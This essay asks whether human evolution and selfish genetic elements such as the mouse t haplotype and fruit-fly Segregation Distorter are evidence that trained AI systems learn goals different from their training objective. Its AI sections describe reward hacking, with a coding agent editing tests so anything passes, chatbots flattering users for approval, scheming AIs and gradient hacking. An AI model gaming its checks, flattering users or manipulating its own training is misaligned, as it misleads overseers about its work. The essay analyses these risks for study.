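# Selfish genes, cancer and the evolution of cooperation as evidence about the goals AI systems learn

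## The argument from human evolution, and the background to the other cases

The argument from human evolution comes from AI safety, the study of the harm AI could do and how to prevent it. Natural selection shaped humans by a single standard, how well they passed on their genes, yet people mostly care about other things, such as food, sex, friendship and status. Developers train AI systems to increase a numerical score, and the systems might similarly end up with goals that differ from that score.

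Humans are one of many products of selection, and in some of the others, part of a living thing or group works against the whole. Certain stretches of DNA end up in more than their fair share of sperm or eggs, which harms the animal that carries them. Cancer cells multiply until they kill the body they belong to. Some microbes live off substances that their neighbours make and contribute none themselves, and some honeybee workers lay eggs in a colony where the queen does nearly all the reproducing. Biologists have also found mechanisms that restrain such parts. Whether these cases are further evidence for the argument from human evolution depends on what exactly selection acted on in each.

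### What selection favoured and what people want

An organism's genome is all its DNA, and a gene is a stretch of that DNA that affects some trait. Most populations contain several variants, or alleles, of many genes. Natural selection happens when individuals differ in a heritable trait and those with one form of it leave more offspring than the rest. The gene variants behind that form then become more common, regardless of whether they will be useful in the future.

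Fitness measures this success. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) defines an individual's fitness as its lineage's share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one. A bird that makes up 1% of a population and whose chicks make up 2% of the next has a fitness of 2, and average fitness is always 1. A gene variant can also spread when its carrier helps relatives, since they often carry copies of it. Inclusive fitness counts these effects on relatives as well, and writers on AI usually say that selection favoured "inclusive genetic fitness" in humans.

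Contraception is the standard example of people pursuing something other than reproductive success. Sex usually led to children eventually, so a desire for sex spread. People still have that desire, but many now use pills and condoms to have sex without having children.

Food is another example. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask why people like junk food when an instinct for healthy food would have served their genes better. They answer that human ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. Tying pleasure to a sweet taste took only a small genetic change to an existing brain, while tying it to nutrition would have required genes that built the concept first. Sweetness went along with useful calories at the time, so the simpler solution worked.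 Similarly, a squirrel with an urge to hoard nuts survives the winter even if it doesn't know that winter is coming.

The argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. Over many generations, natural selection changed human ancestors by one criterion, the spread of gene variants.
2. The result was minds with goals, and the criterion is not among those goals.
3. In ancestral conditions, people who pursued their goals spread their gene variants anyway. In modern conditions they often do not.
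4. Training an AI system is also a search, over many small steps, for a system that does well by one criterion.
5. So a trained AI system may have goals that agreed with its criterion during training and come apart from it later.

Much depends on how likely the last step is. Yudkowsky and Soares think a powerful AI grown in this way will very likely pursue something strange and useless to people, and they expect human extinction as a side effect. The human example supports the weaker claim, that such a gap can happen, much better than it supports any estimate of how often it will.

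### How training works

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest networks have billions or trillions of them. The network passes an input, such as text converted to numbers, through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce an output, such as a guess at the next word. Developers write the procedure that sets the parameters rather than choosing the values themselves.

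That procedure is usually some form of gradient descent. It needs a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. It calculates how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a toy network might have one parameter, *w*, which multiplies its input. If *w* is 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the network outputs 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a slightly larger *w* would lower the error. With a step size (the "learning rate") of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Real training repeats this a huge number of times, adjusting all the parameters at once. The tutorial *Gradient Descent* compares it to walking downhill in a landscape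 with many valleys, where the walker can get stuck in one that is not the lowest.

Natural selection has no counterpart to the slope calculation. The evolutionary biologist Holly Elmore writes in *Genes did misalignment first* that it makes no estimate of which direction is better. Some genotypes reproduce more than others. But both processes keep what scored well, whatever mechanism produced the score.

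Gradient descent on its own suits tasks with a known right answer. Reinforcement learning covers tasks where the system has to act before it receives a score, called the reward. The system tries different courses of action, and training adjusts its parameters, usually by gradient descent again, to make those that earned more reward more likely. For chatbots, the reward often comes from people's judgements of which answers are better, or from a second network trained to predict those judgements. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the optimist stresses how constrained this process is in practice. It reinforces behaviour that has earned reward, often with a penalty for straying far from the network's behaviour before reinforcement learning.

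In either kind of training, the training objective is the score that the procedure is set up to improve. The learned goal is whatever the finished system actually pursues, if it pursues anything. Developers choose the training objective, but they do not write the learned goal, and with current methods they cannot simply read it off the parameters.

### The 2019 version of the argument

LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, traces the idea to a 2003 mailing-list thread by Wei Dai and to a text by Yudkowsky on "optimization daemons", probably from 2016. The standard reference is Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

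Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer strictly, as a system that internally searches through possibilities for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because a human designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches through parameter values. Most networks it produces are probably more like the bottle cap, in that they follow rules of thumb that work rather than search. But a network could also run a search of its own, for instance by comparing plans and picking the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word they gloss as "below") and the training procedure the base optimizer. They point out that the two may have different objectives.

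The paper uses evolution as its illustration. Natural selection is the base optimizer, and its objective is, to a first approximation, inclusive genetic fitness. Plants carry out rules of thumb that selection has tuned, while human brains search for ways to reach goals, so people do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. People generally do not care how common their gene variants are, so when they act in new ways for their own ends, they can do very badly by evolution's objective. The paper's example is a decision not to have children. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes the same mapping before criticizing it. In this analogy, an outer algorithm such as gradient descent automatically searches for an inner one, the trained model, as evolution found the algorithm that the human brain runs.

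Why would a search produce another searcher at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let the base optimizer have a total of *P* units of optimization power to spend, and let the world consist of *N* different situations, each needing its own behaviour. Giving the learned system the ability to do *x* units of its own searching costs *f(x)*, and the remainder is spread over all *N* situations. The optimization available in any one situation is then

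$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Only the first term shrinks as the number of situations grows. As an example with invented numbers, let *P* be 1,000, and let an ability that adds *x* = 10 units in each situation use 500 of it. With 10 situations, pure tuning gives 100 units in each, and tuning plus search gives only 60. With 1,000 situations, pure tuning gives 1 unit and tuning plus search gives 10.5. On this account, plants stay simple because selection has to divide its tuning among many situations, and animals with nervous systems do better in a varied world because they can work out what to do as situations arise. An AI system that faces varied tasks would be under similar pressure.

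A footnote in the paper says that its analogy with evolution simplifies the real situation and probably will not survive close scrutiny. It adds that the analogy is there to convey the concepts and serves "to some extent" as an existence proof. The paper's case about machine learning rests on its later arguments, including the toy model. Some readers have since relied on the comparison with evolution much more than the paper does.

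### Two ways for training to go wrong

Two kinds of fault can lead an AI system to do something its developers did not want, and the comparison with evolution fits one better than the other.

Reward hacking is getting a high training or test score in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the agent edits the tests so that anything passes. The designers wanted working software, but the agent gets an excellent score whether or not its program works.

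Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the training objective only in the training situations, and then pursues that goal in new ones. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent in a maze earns 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same points in training, so the reward does not favor either goal. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for a door, or it may go competently to a red object. In the second case, its skill carries over to the new maze without the intended goal.

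A quick way to tell goal misgeneralization from a badly chosen score is to check the score during the unwanted behaviour. The agent that edits its tests is scoring well, while the agent standing beside a red object in the maze is scoring 0. Contraception looks like the maze case, because a couple who choose to have no children (and do not make up for it through their relatives) score badly on fitness. The human example is therefore mainly an example of goal misgeneralization. It provides little evidence about badly chosen scores, because nobody designed evolution or chose a score for it.

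The literature does not always distinguish the two problems. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss their squirrel example alongside chatbots that flatter users, and say that today's systems are learning to do what earns a thumbs-up rather than what is good for people. But if thumbs-ups are the reward, a system that earns them by flattery is meeting its training objective, and the developers have chosen a poor objective. This is reward hacking. It is a serious problem, but evolution's failure to make people care about gene variants is not a precedent for it.

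### One example

In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist defends the appeal to evolution by calling it "our only example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence". The optimist had hoped for evidence about actual machine learning, and complains about hearing the same analogy to an unrelated field for fifteen years.

A pessimist who calls human evolution an existence proof is defending the argument but also admitting its limits. One example can show that a thing happens, but not how often it happens or which features of the process caused it. Billions of people still count as one example, because they share one evolutionary history. We have also seen that example at only one point in an ongoing process. *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks its readers to imagine that human technology stays frozen at its current level while selection goes on acting on people for vastly longer.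 The people who came to dominate might value their own genetic fitness for its own sake, or something close to it, such as having as many children as possible. Or they might hold quite different long-term goals and maximize fitness only as a way to gain power for those goals. *Scheming AIs* offers this only as a "loose analogy", but it shows that the familiar human outcome might not be where the process ends.

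Critics also doubt that the example is a good one. For instance, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that selection can change a brain only through the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves treat that difference as important in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* and advise care with biological analogies.

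An obvious answer to the complaint that there are too few examples is to find more. Elmore looks for them inside organisms, in cancers and in genes that bias inheritance in their own favor, and compares both with gradient hacking, a mostly theoretical possibility in which a model, or part of one, influences how training changes it. These biological examples are plentiful and well studied, and some have arisen many times. But a cancer cell's relation to its body is not obviously the same as a person's relation to evolution, and explaining the difference takes one more idea from biology.

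### Levels of selection

Organisms reproduce at different rates, as do the cells in a body and even groups of organisms, which can grow, split or die out. The level of selection for an evolutionary change is the kind of unit (gene, cell, organism or group) whose differences in reproduction drive that change.

The level of the gene is the least intuitive. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, describe the "gene's-eye view" that biologists worked out in the 1960s and 1970s. It separates replicators, which pass on faithful copies of themselves (usually genes), from vehicles, which interact with the outside world (usually organisms). An organism lasts one generation, but its genes can last for thousands. In sexual species, each gene variant a parent carries normally has a 50% chance of reaching any given offspring, so the main way for a variant to spread is to help build an organism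 that has many offspring. But a variant with a better than 50% chance can spread even while it makes its carriers less fit. A stretch of DNA that raises its own transmission even when this harms the rest of the genome or the organism is called a selfish genetic element. Ågren and Clark compare the genome to a social group, whose members can behave selfishly as in any other group.

Selection at two levels can thus push in opposite directions, and an equation published by George Price in the 1970s makes it possible to add up the pushes. Take a population divided into groups, in which *p* is the share of a group's members that cooperate. In the form given in Frank's *The Price Equation Program* (2018), the change in the average of *p* over one generation is

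$$\Delta \bar{p} = \mathrm{Cov}(W, p) + \mathrm{E}(W\,\Delta p)$$

*W* is a group's fitness, the average number of offspring per member divided by the same average for the whole population. The covariance term measures selection between groups and is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster. The last term measures selection within groups and is the average change in *p* inside them, weighted toward faster-growing groups.

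For example, suppose group A has 8 cooperators and 2 cheaters, and group B has 2 cooperators and 8 cheaters. A cheater is a unit that gains from a group's cooperation while contributing less than its share. Cooperators benefit everyone in their group, so a cheater leaves 1 + 3*p* offspring on average, where *p* is the fraction of cooperators in its group. A cooperator in the same group leaves 0.5 fewer because helping uses resources. Offspring are the same type as their parent.

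| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and cheaters at the start | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 10 and 10 |
| Offspring per cheater | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.54 |
| Total offspring | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Cooperators' share before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Cooperators' share after | 0.773 | 0.147 | 0.564 |

Within each group, cheaters always leave more offspring than cooperators, so the cooperators' share of the group falls. But most cooperators live in the group that produces twice as many offspring as the other. Across both groups, cooperators leave an average of 2.54 offspring and cheaters 1.96, so the cooperators' share of the whole population rises.

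For the split, the average individual leaves 45/20 = 2.25 offspring. Group A's average is 3, so its fitness is 3/2.25 = 1.333, and group B's is 1.5/2.25 = 0.667. Group A is 0.333 above the average fitness and 0.3 above the average share of cooperators, and group B is below by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.333 × 0.3 = +0.100. Within the groups, the share of cooperators falls by 0.027 in A and by 0.053 in B. Weighting each fall by its group's fitness and averaging gives −0.036. The total change is +0.064, which raises the share of cooperators from 0.50 to 0.564.

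The outcome depends on the groups having different proportions of cooperators. If each group has 5 cooperators and 5 cheaters, the between-group term is zero. Cooperators leave 2 offspring each and cheaters leave 2.5, so the cooperators' share drops to 0.444. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* finds the same pattern in a similar model, where a cooperator leaves one offspring and gives each other group member an extra one, while a cheater leaves two and helps nobody. Cooperators also lose their advantage if the groups never re-form. Group A's descendants eventually make up nearly the whole population, so as cooperators decline within group A, they decline in the population as a whole.

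Differences between groups are closely tied to relatedness, which is how much more likely than average two individuals are to share a gene variant through common descent. Gardner shows that the same total change can be split by costs and benefits instead of by groups. Cooperation then spreads when *br* − *c* is above zero, where *c* is the cost to the cooperator, *b* is the benefit of cooperation and *r* is relatedness, measured as a statistical association. This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. In the example, the average cooperator's group is 68% cooperators (counting the cooperator itself) and the average cheater's is 32%, so *r* is the difference, 0.36. In units of relative fitness, *c* is 0.5/2.25 = 0.222 and *b* is 3/2.25 = 1.333, so *br* − *c* is 0.258. Multiplying this by the variance of the trait, 0.25, again gives +0.064.

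The equation does not predict what a real population will do, because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Some biologists have compared it to a footballer's explanation that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner agrees that it is not a forecast but values it as a definition of selection that applies to any number of levels and gives neither term a built-in advantage. The individuals and groups can be cells and bodies, or gene variants and the organisms that carry them. In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger individual. The theory of these transitions addresses how the within-group term became small.

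Levels of selection matter for the argument about AI because a part can harm the whole in different ways. Selection at any level would tend to weed out a couple's use of contraception if selection continued long enough. A gene variant that harms an animal by getting into more than half of its offspring is doing what selection among gene variants favours. The variant also has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it runs no search. So anyone comparing a biological case with a trained AI system first needs to answer two questions. What did selection favour, and among which units? Did the part then do more of what selection had favoured, or something else?

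## The t haplotype, a mouse chromosome region that disables rival sperm

The *t* haplotype is a selfish genetic element in house mice, made up of neighbouring gene variants that a parent passes on together. It takes up about a third of mouse chromosome 17, is probably between one and two million years old, and occurs in all four subspecies of house mouse. A male with one copy passes it to about 90% of his pups instead of half, because it makes the sperm that don't carry it swim badly. Pups that inherit two copies usually die before birth or, if male, are sterile.

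### How inheritance is normally fair

A mouse has two copies of chromosome 17, one from each parent. Sperm and eggs have only one, because they form through meiosis, which halves the number of chromosomes. In a male, a cell duplicates its chromosomes and then divides twice to make four sperm. Two carry the chromosome 17 from his mother, and two carry the one from his father. If all four swim equally well, each version reaches half of his pups.

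Developing sperm are also connected by bridges of cytoplasm (the material inside a cell), so a sperm can use proteins from genes it does not carry, as Friocourt, Perrin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*. This sharing should make sperm with different genes behave alike. It also makes sabotage difficult, because a harmful protein that spreads through the bridges reaches every sperm, including those with the gene for it.

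In meiotic drive, a gene variant or chromosome, called the driver, passes to more than the expected half of offspring. Female meiosis makes only one egg, and the other products are small cells that die, so a driver can reach more offspring by ending up on the egg's side when the cell divides. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of maize chromosome 10 gets into roughly 70% to 83% of offspring this way. In males, drivers usually reach more offspring by damaging the sperm that lack them.

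### Four driver genes and a responder

The *t* haplotype has at least four driver genes and one responder gene. In a male with one *t* chromosome and one ordinary one, they work as follows.

1. Before meiosis, the driver genes (*Tagap1*, *Fgd2*, *Nme3* and *Tiam2*) make proteins that end up in all of the developing sperm.
2. Together, these proteins overactivate SMOK, an enzyme that helps control how a sperm's tail beats. Sperm with overactive SMOK thrash about but make little forward progress.
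3. Late in development, the responder makes an altered form of SMOK that counteracts the problem. Its product does not cross the bridges, so it protects only the sperm that carry *t*.

Biologists call this a poison-antidote system. The male still ejaculates equal numbers of both kinds of sperm, but those with *t* are much more likely to reach an egg.

The system works only if the driver and responder genes stay together. Matching chromosomes normally swap segments during meiosis, and a swap in the wrong place would create a chromosome with driver genes but no responder, which would disable the sperm that carried it. The *t* haplotype has five inversions, stretches of DNA in reversed order, that largely prevent swaps with an ordinary chromosome 17.

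But the inversions also lock in harmful mutations, because they suppress the swapping that elsewhere in the genome can separate a bad mutation from useful genes nearby. A mutation that does little harm in a single copy can therefore spread along with the driver genes, even if two copies are fatal. There are at least 16 known variants of the *t* haplotype. Two copies of the same variant usually kill the embryo, while a male with two different variants generally survives but is sterile.

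### What the *t* haplotype gains and what it costs

Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, measured how often descendants of wild Swiss mice passed on *t*. Carrier males mated with ordinary females passed it to 89.7% of 175 pups, while carrier females mated with ordinary males passed it to 51.8% of 203 pups, which is not statistically different from half. Other studies of wild mice have found that carrier males pass *t* to between 88% and 99% of their pups.

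The same team mated carriers with each other and examined the mothers' wombs for scars left by embryos. Females in all the crosses started with about 7.6 embryos on average, but carriers mated to carriers had about 4.2 live births. Their litters at birth were about 40% smaller than those of carrier females mated to ordinary males, which is close to what the transmission figures predict. If a mother passes *t* to half of her embryos and a father to 90%, 45% of the embryos get two copies.

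Carrier males also do badly when a female mates with more than one male in the same fertile period (polyandry). Sutter and Lindholm (2015), in *Detrimental effects of an autosomal selfish genetic element on sperm competitiveness*, found that carriers competing with ordinary males fathered 11% of embryos, regardless of who mated first. Losing half their sperm does not explain so low a figure, because a male with half as many working sperm as his rival should still father about a third of the embryos.

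The *t* haplotype probably damages its own sperm as well. *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice* (Winkler and Lindholm, 2022) compared sperm from 34 carriers and 46 ordinary males. The fastest quarter of each carrier's sperm should be mostly *t* sperm, yet these were slower and swam less straight than the fastest quarter from ordinary males. This suggests that the responder only partly protects *t* sperm, though nobody can yet label living sperm by genotype to check directly. The *t* haplotype can still gain inside a male if it harms the other sperm more.

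### How common it should be

A short calculation shows how common the *t* haplotype should become if inheriting two copies is always fatal. Suppose a fraction *x* of adults of each sex are carriers, mice pair at random, each female mates with one male, and carriers are otherwise as healthy as other mice. Let *m* be the share of offspring to which a carrier male passes *t*.

Half of a carrier female's eggs have *t*, so the fraction among all eggs is *x*/2. Among the sperm that fertilize them, it is *mx*. The fraction of embryos with two copies is therefore *mx*²/2, and these all die. The fraction with one copy is

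$$\frac{x}{2}(1-mx)+\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right)mx = x\left(\frac{1}{2}+m-mx\right)$$

Dividing by the fraction of embryos that survive gives the carriers' share of the next generation:

$$x' = \frac{x\left(\frac{1}{2}+m-mx\right)}{1-\frac{mx^2}{2}}$$

While *t* is rare, carriers almost never mate with each other, and their share is multiplied by about ½ + *m* every generation. With *m* = 0.9 that is growth of 40% per generation. As carriers become common, more embryos get two copies and growth slows. It stops when *x*′ = *x*, which simplifies to (1 − *x*)² = 1/*m* − 1. The equilibrium is then

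$$x = 1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}-1}$$

With fair inheritance (*m* = 0.5), the share of adults that carry *t* is zero, so a lethal variant with no other effect disappears. The share is two thirds with *m* = 0.9 and about 90% with *m* = 0.99. If males always passed on *t*, every living mouse would be a carrier.

At the two-thirds equilibrium, a fifth of all embryos die from having two copies of *t*. The Price equation shows how *t* persists anyway, if we treat each fertilized egg as a group whose two members are its copies of chromosome 17. Among fertilized eggs, 46.7% of these copies are *t*. The deaths reduce this to 33.3% among adults, and biased transmission brings it back to 46.7% in the next generation's fertilized eggs. Selection between mice thus lowers the frequency of *t* by 0.133, and selection between the chromosomes inside them raises it by the same amount.

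Selection among chromosome copies therefore favours the *t* haplotype, even though it harms the mice by killing some embryos and making some sons sterile.

### Why wild mice carry it less often

In real populations, between 0% and about 30% of mice carry *t*, far below two thirds. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues call this the "*t* frequency paradox" in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (2011), and review half a century of attempts to resolve it. Suppressors, which are genes elsewhere in the genome that stop the driver from gaining its advantage, could explain the low frequency, but they seem to be rare in wild mice.

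Much of the evidence on the other candidates comes from one barn near Zurich. Researchers released 12 wild mice there in 2002, including four carriers, and provided food, water and 40 nest boxes. The mice could come and go through gaps in the walls. The *t* haplotype made up 24% of chromosome copies among the first 50 adults, so about 48% of those mice were carriers. By summer 2008, after the team had sampled 2,177 pups, its estimated share had fallen to 4.5%, or about 9% of mice.

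Carrier males survived about as well as other males, and carrier females lived longer than other females, so poor survival of carriers does not explain the decline. Inbreeding can also reduce *t*, because it produces more embryos with two copies, but it did not increase noticeably over the period.

Mate choice is harder to rule out. Carrier females would have larger litters if they avoided carrier males, and in laboratory mazes they spent more time near the scent of ordinary males. In the barn, Lindholm and colleagues used genetic tests to identify the fathers of 186 pups. Carrier males had fathered 34% of the carrier females' pups and 64% of the other females' pups. Some of that gap exists because embryos with two copies of the t haplotype die before anyone can count them. Correcting for those deaths raises the 34% to 46%, and the remaining difference is only just statistically significant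 (*p* = 0.048). Later laboratory experiments, in which researchers could watch the matings, found no sign that females discriminated against carriers.

Polyandry has better support. In *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (2020), Manser, König and Lindholm examined 682 litters born in the barn between 2006 and 2010. They found that 47% had more than one father, and estimated the true rate of multiple mating at about 61%, because some females must have mated with several males but had all their pups by one of them. Among 249 males that had fathered pups, carriers were as successful as other males when they had no competition, but their success fell more steeply as the number of competitors rose. Only 11.8% of pups in this period were carriers, while the model without polyandry predicts 66%.

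The team then added polyandry to the model, using the 11% success rate from the controlled matings. The model then predicts that *t* dies out if more than 58% of litters involve multiple mating. The barn's estimated rate was 61%, and *t* disappeared from the barn within a decade. But the margin is small compared with the uncertainty, which runs from 52% to 74% for the threshold and from 56% to 66% for the barn. The model's explanation for why *t* was rare there is therefore much more secure than its explanation for why *t* disappeared.

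A threshold like this might also explain why carriers are fairly common in some places and absent from others. When *t* is rare, a carrier male's competitors are nearly always ordinary males, and he usually loses to them, so a small increase in polyandry can cause a population to lose *t*. Polyandry rises with population density, and *t* tends to be rarer in larger populations.

The barn study found no evidence that females had evolved to mate with more males, even though doing so protects carrier females from losing embryos. Carrier females were no more polyandrous than others, and polyandry was barely heritable, although the study could easily have missed a small effect because so few carriers were left. Polyandry still restrained *t* in the barn, whether or not it had evolved for that purpose.

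### Do carriers leave home more often?

Some of the decline in the barn may have come from carriers moving out. In field records, young carriers were 48% more likely to emigrate than other young mice at average population density. Runge and Lindholm (2021), in *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*, tested whether carriers were more likely to emigrate, using 136 mice, half of them carriers, in 12 outdoor enclosures of 7 square metres each. Seven enclosures began with 8 mice each and five with 16. To leave, a mouse had to swim across a water barrier.

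Sixteen carriers and eight ordinary mice left. With only 24 departures, the evidence for a difference is fairly weak (*p* = 0.049, or 0.03 after adjusting for males leaving more often). Runge and Lindholm had expected the gap to be wider in crowded enclosures, as in the field records. A quarter of carriers left at either density, while 8% of ordinary mice left when crowded and 20% left at low density, but this pattern could easily be due to chance.

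Leaving could help *t* spread for two reasons. A carrier that moves to a less crowded place should face less sperm competition, and one that moves away from other carriers is less likely to have embryos with two copies. In *Selfish migrants*, Runge, Kokko and Lindholm (2022) simulated mice on 49 habitat patches, with genes for dispersal on both versions of chromosome 17. In the simplest model with realistic costs, carriers evolved to be about 7 percentage points more likely to disperse than other mice, though the 95% interval ran from −1 to 15 points. The difference shrank as polyandry became rarer. It reversed, though not clearly, when females mated only once and half of the embryos with two copies survived. Because the simulations put dispersal genes on the *t* haplotype from the start, they show that it could evolve to make mice more likely to leave, but not that it has.

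## Segregation Distorter in fruit flies, and the genes that suppress it

Suppressors of the *t* haplotype seem to be rare, but suppressors of a similar driver in fruit flies are common. Segregation Distorter, or *SD*, is a version of chromosome 2 in *Drosophila melanogaster*, the usual laboratory fruit fly. A male with one *SD* chromosome and one ordinary one can pass *SD* to nearly all of his offspring, because the sperm with the ordinary chromosome die. *SD* occurs in most populations worldwide, but at frequencies below 10%.

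The main driver gene is a shortened extra copy of *RanGAP*, a gene whose normal product helps move molecules in and out of the cell nucleus. Its target, *Responder*, is a stretch of chromosome 2 where a sequence of about 120 DNA letters repeats many times. Developing sperm have to repack their DNA, and the driver disrupts this in sperm with a long *Responder* block, so those sperm die. Chromosomes with fewer than about 100 repeats are safe, and *SD* chromosomes have short blocks. Some *SD* chromosomes also carry genes that make the driver kill more sperm. As in the *t* haplotype, inversions keep the driver, the short block and these other genes together.

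Sperm with *t* survive because they make an antidote, whereas sperm with *SD* survive because they lack the target. An ordinary chromosome 2 could therefore escape *SD* by losing most of its repeats. A gene anywhere in the genome could also interfere with the killing.

### A survey of North Carolina flies

Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, looked for both kinds of escape in 90 inbred strains descended from wild North Carolina flies. Most strains still had the target. Three methods of counting its repeats gave averages between 946 and 1,782. Two strains had fewer than 100 repeats by one method, though not by the other two. When *SD* was paired with chromosomes from these two strains, it reached less than 56% of offspring, so their targets are probably insensitive.

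To find suppressors, the team crossed every strain in both directions with flies carrying a strong *SD* chromosome from Wisconsin. A son gets his X chromosome from his mother, so sons of North Carolina mothers had that strain's X and half of its other chromosomes, while sons of *SD* mothers had an X known to have no suppressors. The team then mated the sons and counted how many of their offspring inherited *SD*, which should be all of them if the sons had no suppressors.

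Among the 88 strains with sensitive targets, 74 (84%) brought the share below 90% when the sons had the strain's own X, and 51 (58%) still did when the sons had the suppressor-free X. According to the paper's abstract, 52 of 90 strains have suppressors "located on the X chromosome or autosomes" (the chromosomes other than X and Y), but 52 is close to the count for autosomes alone (51), and the total in the results is 74.

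A cut-off of 90% is lenient, since a chromosome that reaches 85% of offspring is still a strong driver. Some of the 51 strains may also have had moderately short *Responder* blocks rather than suppressors. But the X chromosome clearly matters. In 46 strains, *SD* reached a significantly smaller share of offspring when paired with the strain's own X, and in 39 of these the share fell by more than 10 percentage points. The Y chromosome showed no sign of suppressors.

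Chang and colleagues then mapped one strong suppressor on the X. They made 239 X chromosomes that each combined parts of a suppressing X and an ordinary one, and about 54% of these suppressed *SD*. The share of offspring inheriting *SD* clustered around two values, about 55% and 100%, as expected if a single region causes most of the suppression. That region contains 88 genes. *SD* males with the suppressor had an average of 225 offspring, compared with 104 for those without it. The suppressor apparently rescues sperm that *SD* would have killed, and a male that fathers twice as many offspring passes on twice as many copies of the suppressor.

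Chang and colleagues conclude that suppressors, together with the harm *SD* does to flies, probably keep it rare in the United States. The survey fits this well but doesn't show what made the suppressors common. An earlier study found them at high frequency in a Texas population without *SD*, so some may have spread for other reasons. None of the DNA variants that mark the mapped suppressor occurred in more than half of the 39 strains whose X chromosome strongly suppressed *SD*, so other X suppressors must exist. This variety is also unexplained, though different *SD* chromosomes may require different suppressors.

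### The parliament of genes

The biologist Egbert Leigh gave a general reason to expect suppressors. A selfish element benefits itself and perhaps a few genes near it, but it lowers the fitness of the organism that all the other genes depend on. Selection therefore favours variants of those other genes that stop it. Such a variant is likely to arise because the other genes are far more numerous. Leigh called this the "parliament of genes", a phrase that a University of Oxford summary traces to his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*.

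Each suppressor has to spread through its own advantage, although the metaphor suggests a collective decision. Veller (2022) calculates that advantage in *Mendel's First Law*. Suppose a driver is passed to a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of the offspring of parents with one copy, and individuals with two copies lose a fraction *s* of their fitness. Without suppression, the driver's frequency settles at *p* = *t*/*s*, which is one half when *t* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.1.

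Now a suppressor appears on a different chromosome. It gets no direct benefit from fair inheritance, because it reaches half of the offspring either way. It benefits indirectly because fewer of those offspring also inherit the harmful driver. Half of all individuals have one copy of the driver, and in them the suppressor reduces the share of offspring that inherit it by 2.5 percentage points. An offspring that inherits the driver loses 5% of its fitness on average, because it has a one-in-two chance of getting a second copy from the other parent. Multiplying these three numbers (one half, 2.5% and 5%) gives the suppressor an advantage of about 0.06% from one generation of suppression. Over generations, the suppressor becomes more strongly associated with driver-free offspring, which roughly doubles the advantage to 0.125%.

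A new variant with so small an advantage usually disappears by chance, and this one has about a 1 in 400 chance of becoming established. A suppressor right beside the driver's position has a better chance, about 1 in 40 when averaged over chromosomes with and without the driver. If it arises on a chromosome without the driver, it stays with the fitter version and has an advantage of 2.5%, but on a driver chromosome it almost certainly dies out.

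But genes on other chromosomes are much more numerous, so they may supply most suppressors. In the simplest version of Veller's model, with equal-sized chromosomes that never swap segments, they do if there are more than 1 + 1/(2*t*) chromosome pairs. For the weak driver above, the threshold is 11 pairs. For a driver with complete success in males and none in females, the average *t* is 0.5 and the threshold is two pairs. Any fitness loss from suppression matters too. In the earlier example, a suppressor that lowered fitness by 1% could spread if it were beside the driver, but not if it were on another chromosome.

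Leigh's argument is therefore strongest when the driver is powerful and its suppressors do little harm to the organisms that carry them. *SD* is powerful, and many of its suppressors are on the X chromosome and chromosome 3, where they don't benefit when chromosome 2 is passed on more often.

### When a suppressor pays

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, ask how far selfish elements can push an organism's traits away from the values that are best for the organism. Their "distorter" changes a trait by an amount *k*. This gets it into a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of offspring, and it reduces the carrier's number of offspring from 1 to 1 − *c*. A rare distorter is nearly always present in one copy, so its frequency changes by a factor of (1 + *t*)(1 − *c*) per generation. It spreads when this is greater than 1, which simplifies to

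$$c < t(1-c)$$

The right side is the distorter's gain from biased transmission, and the left side is its loss from its carriers having fewer offspring. In this model, once the distorter starts to spread, it continues until every individual has it, unless a suppressor appears.

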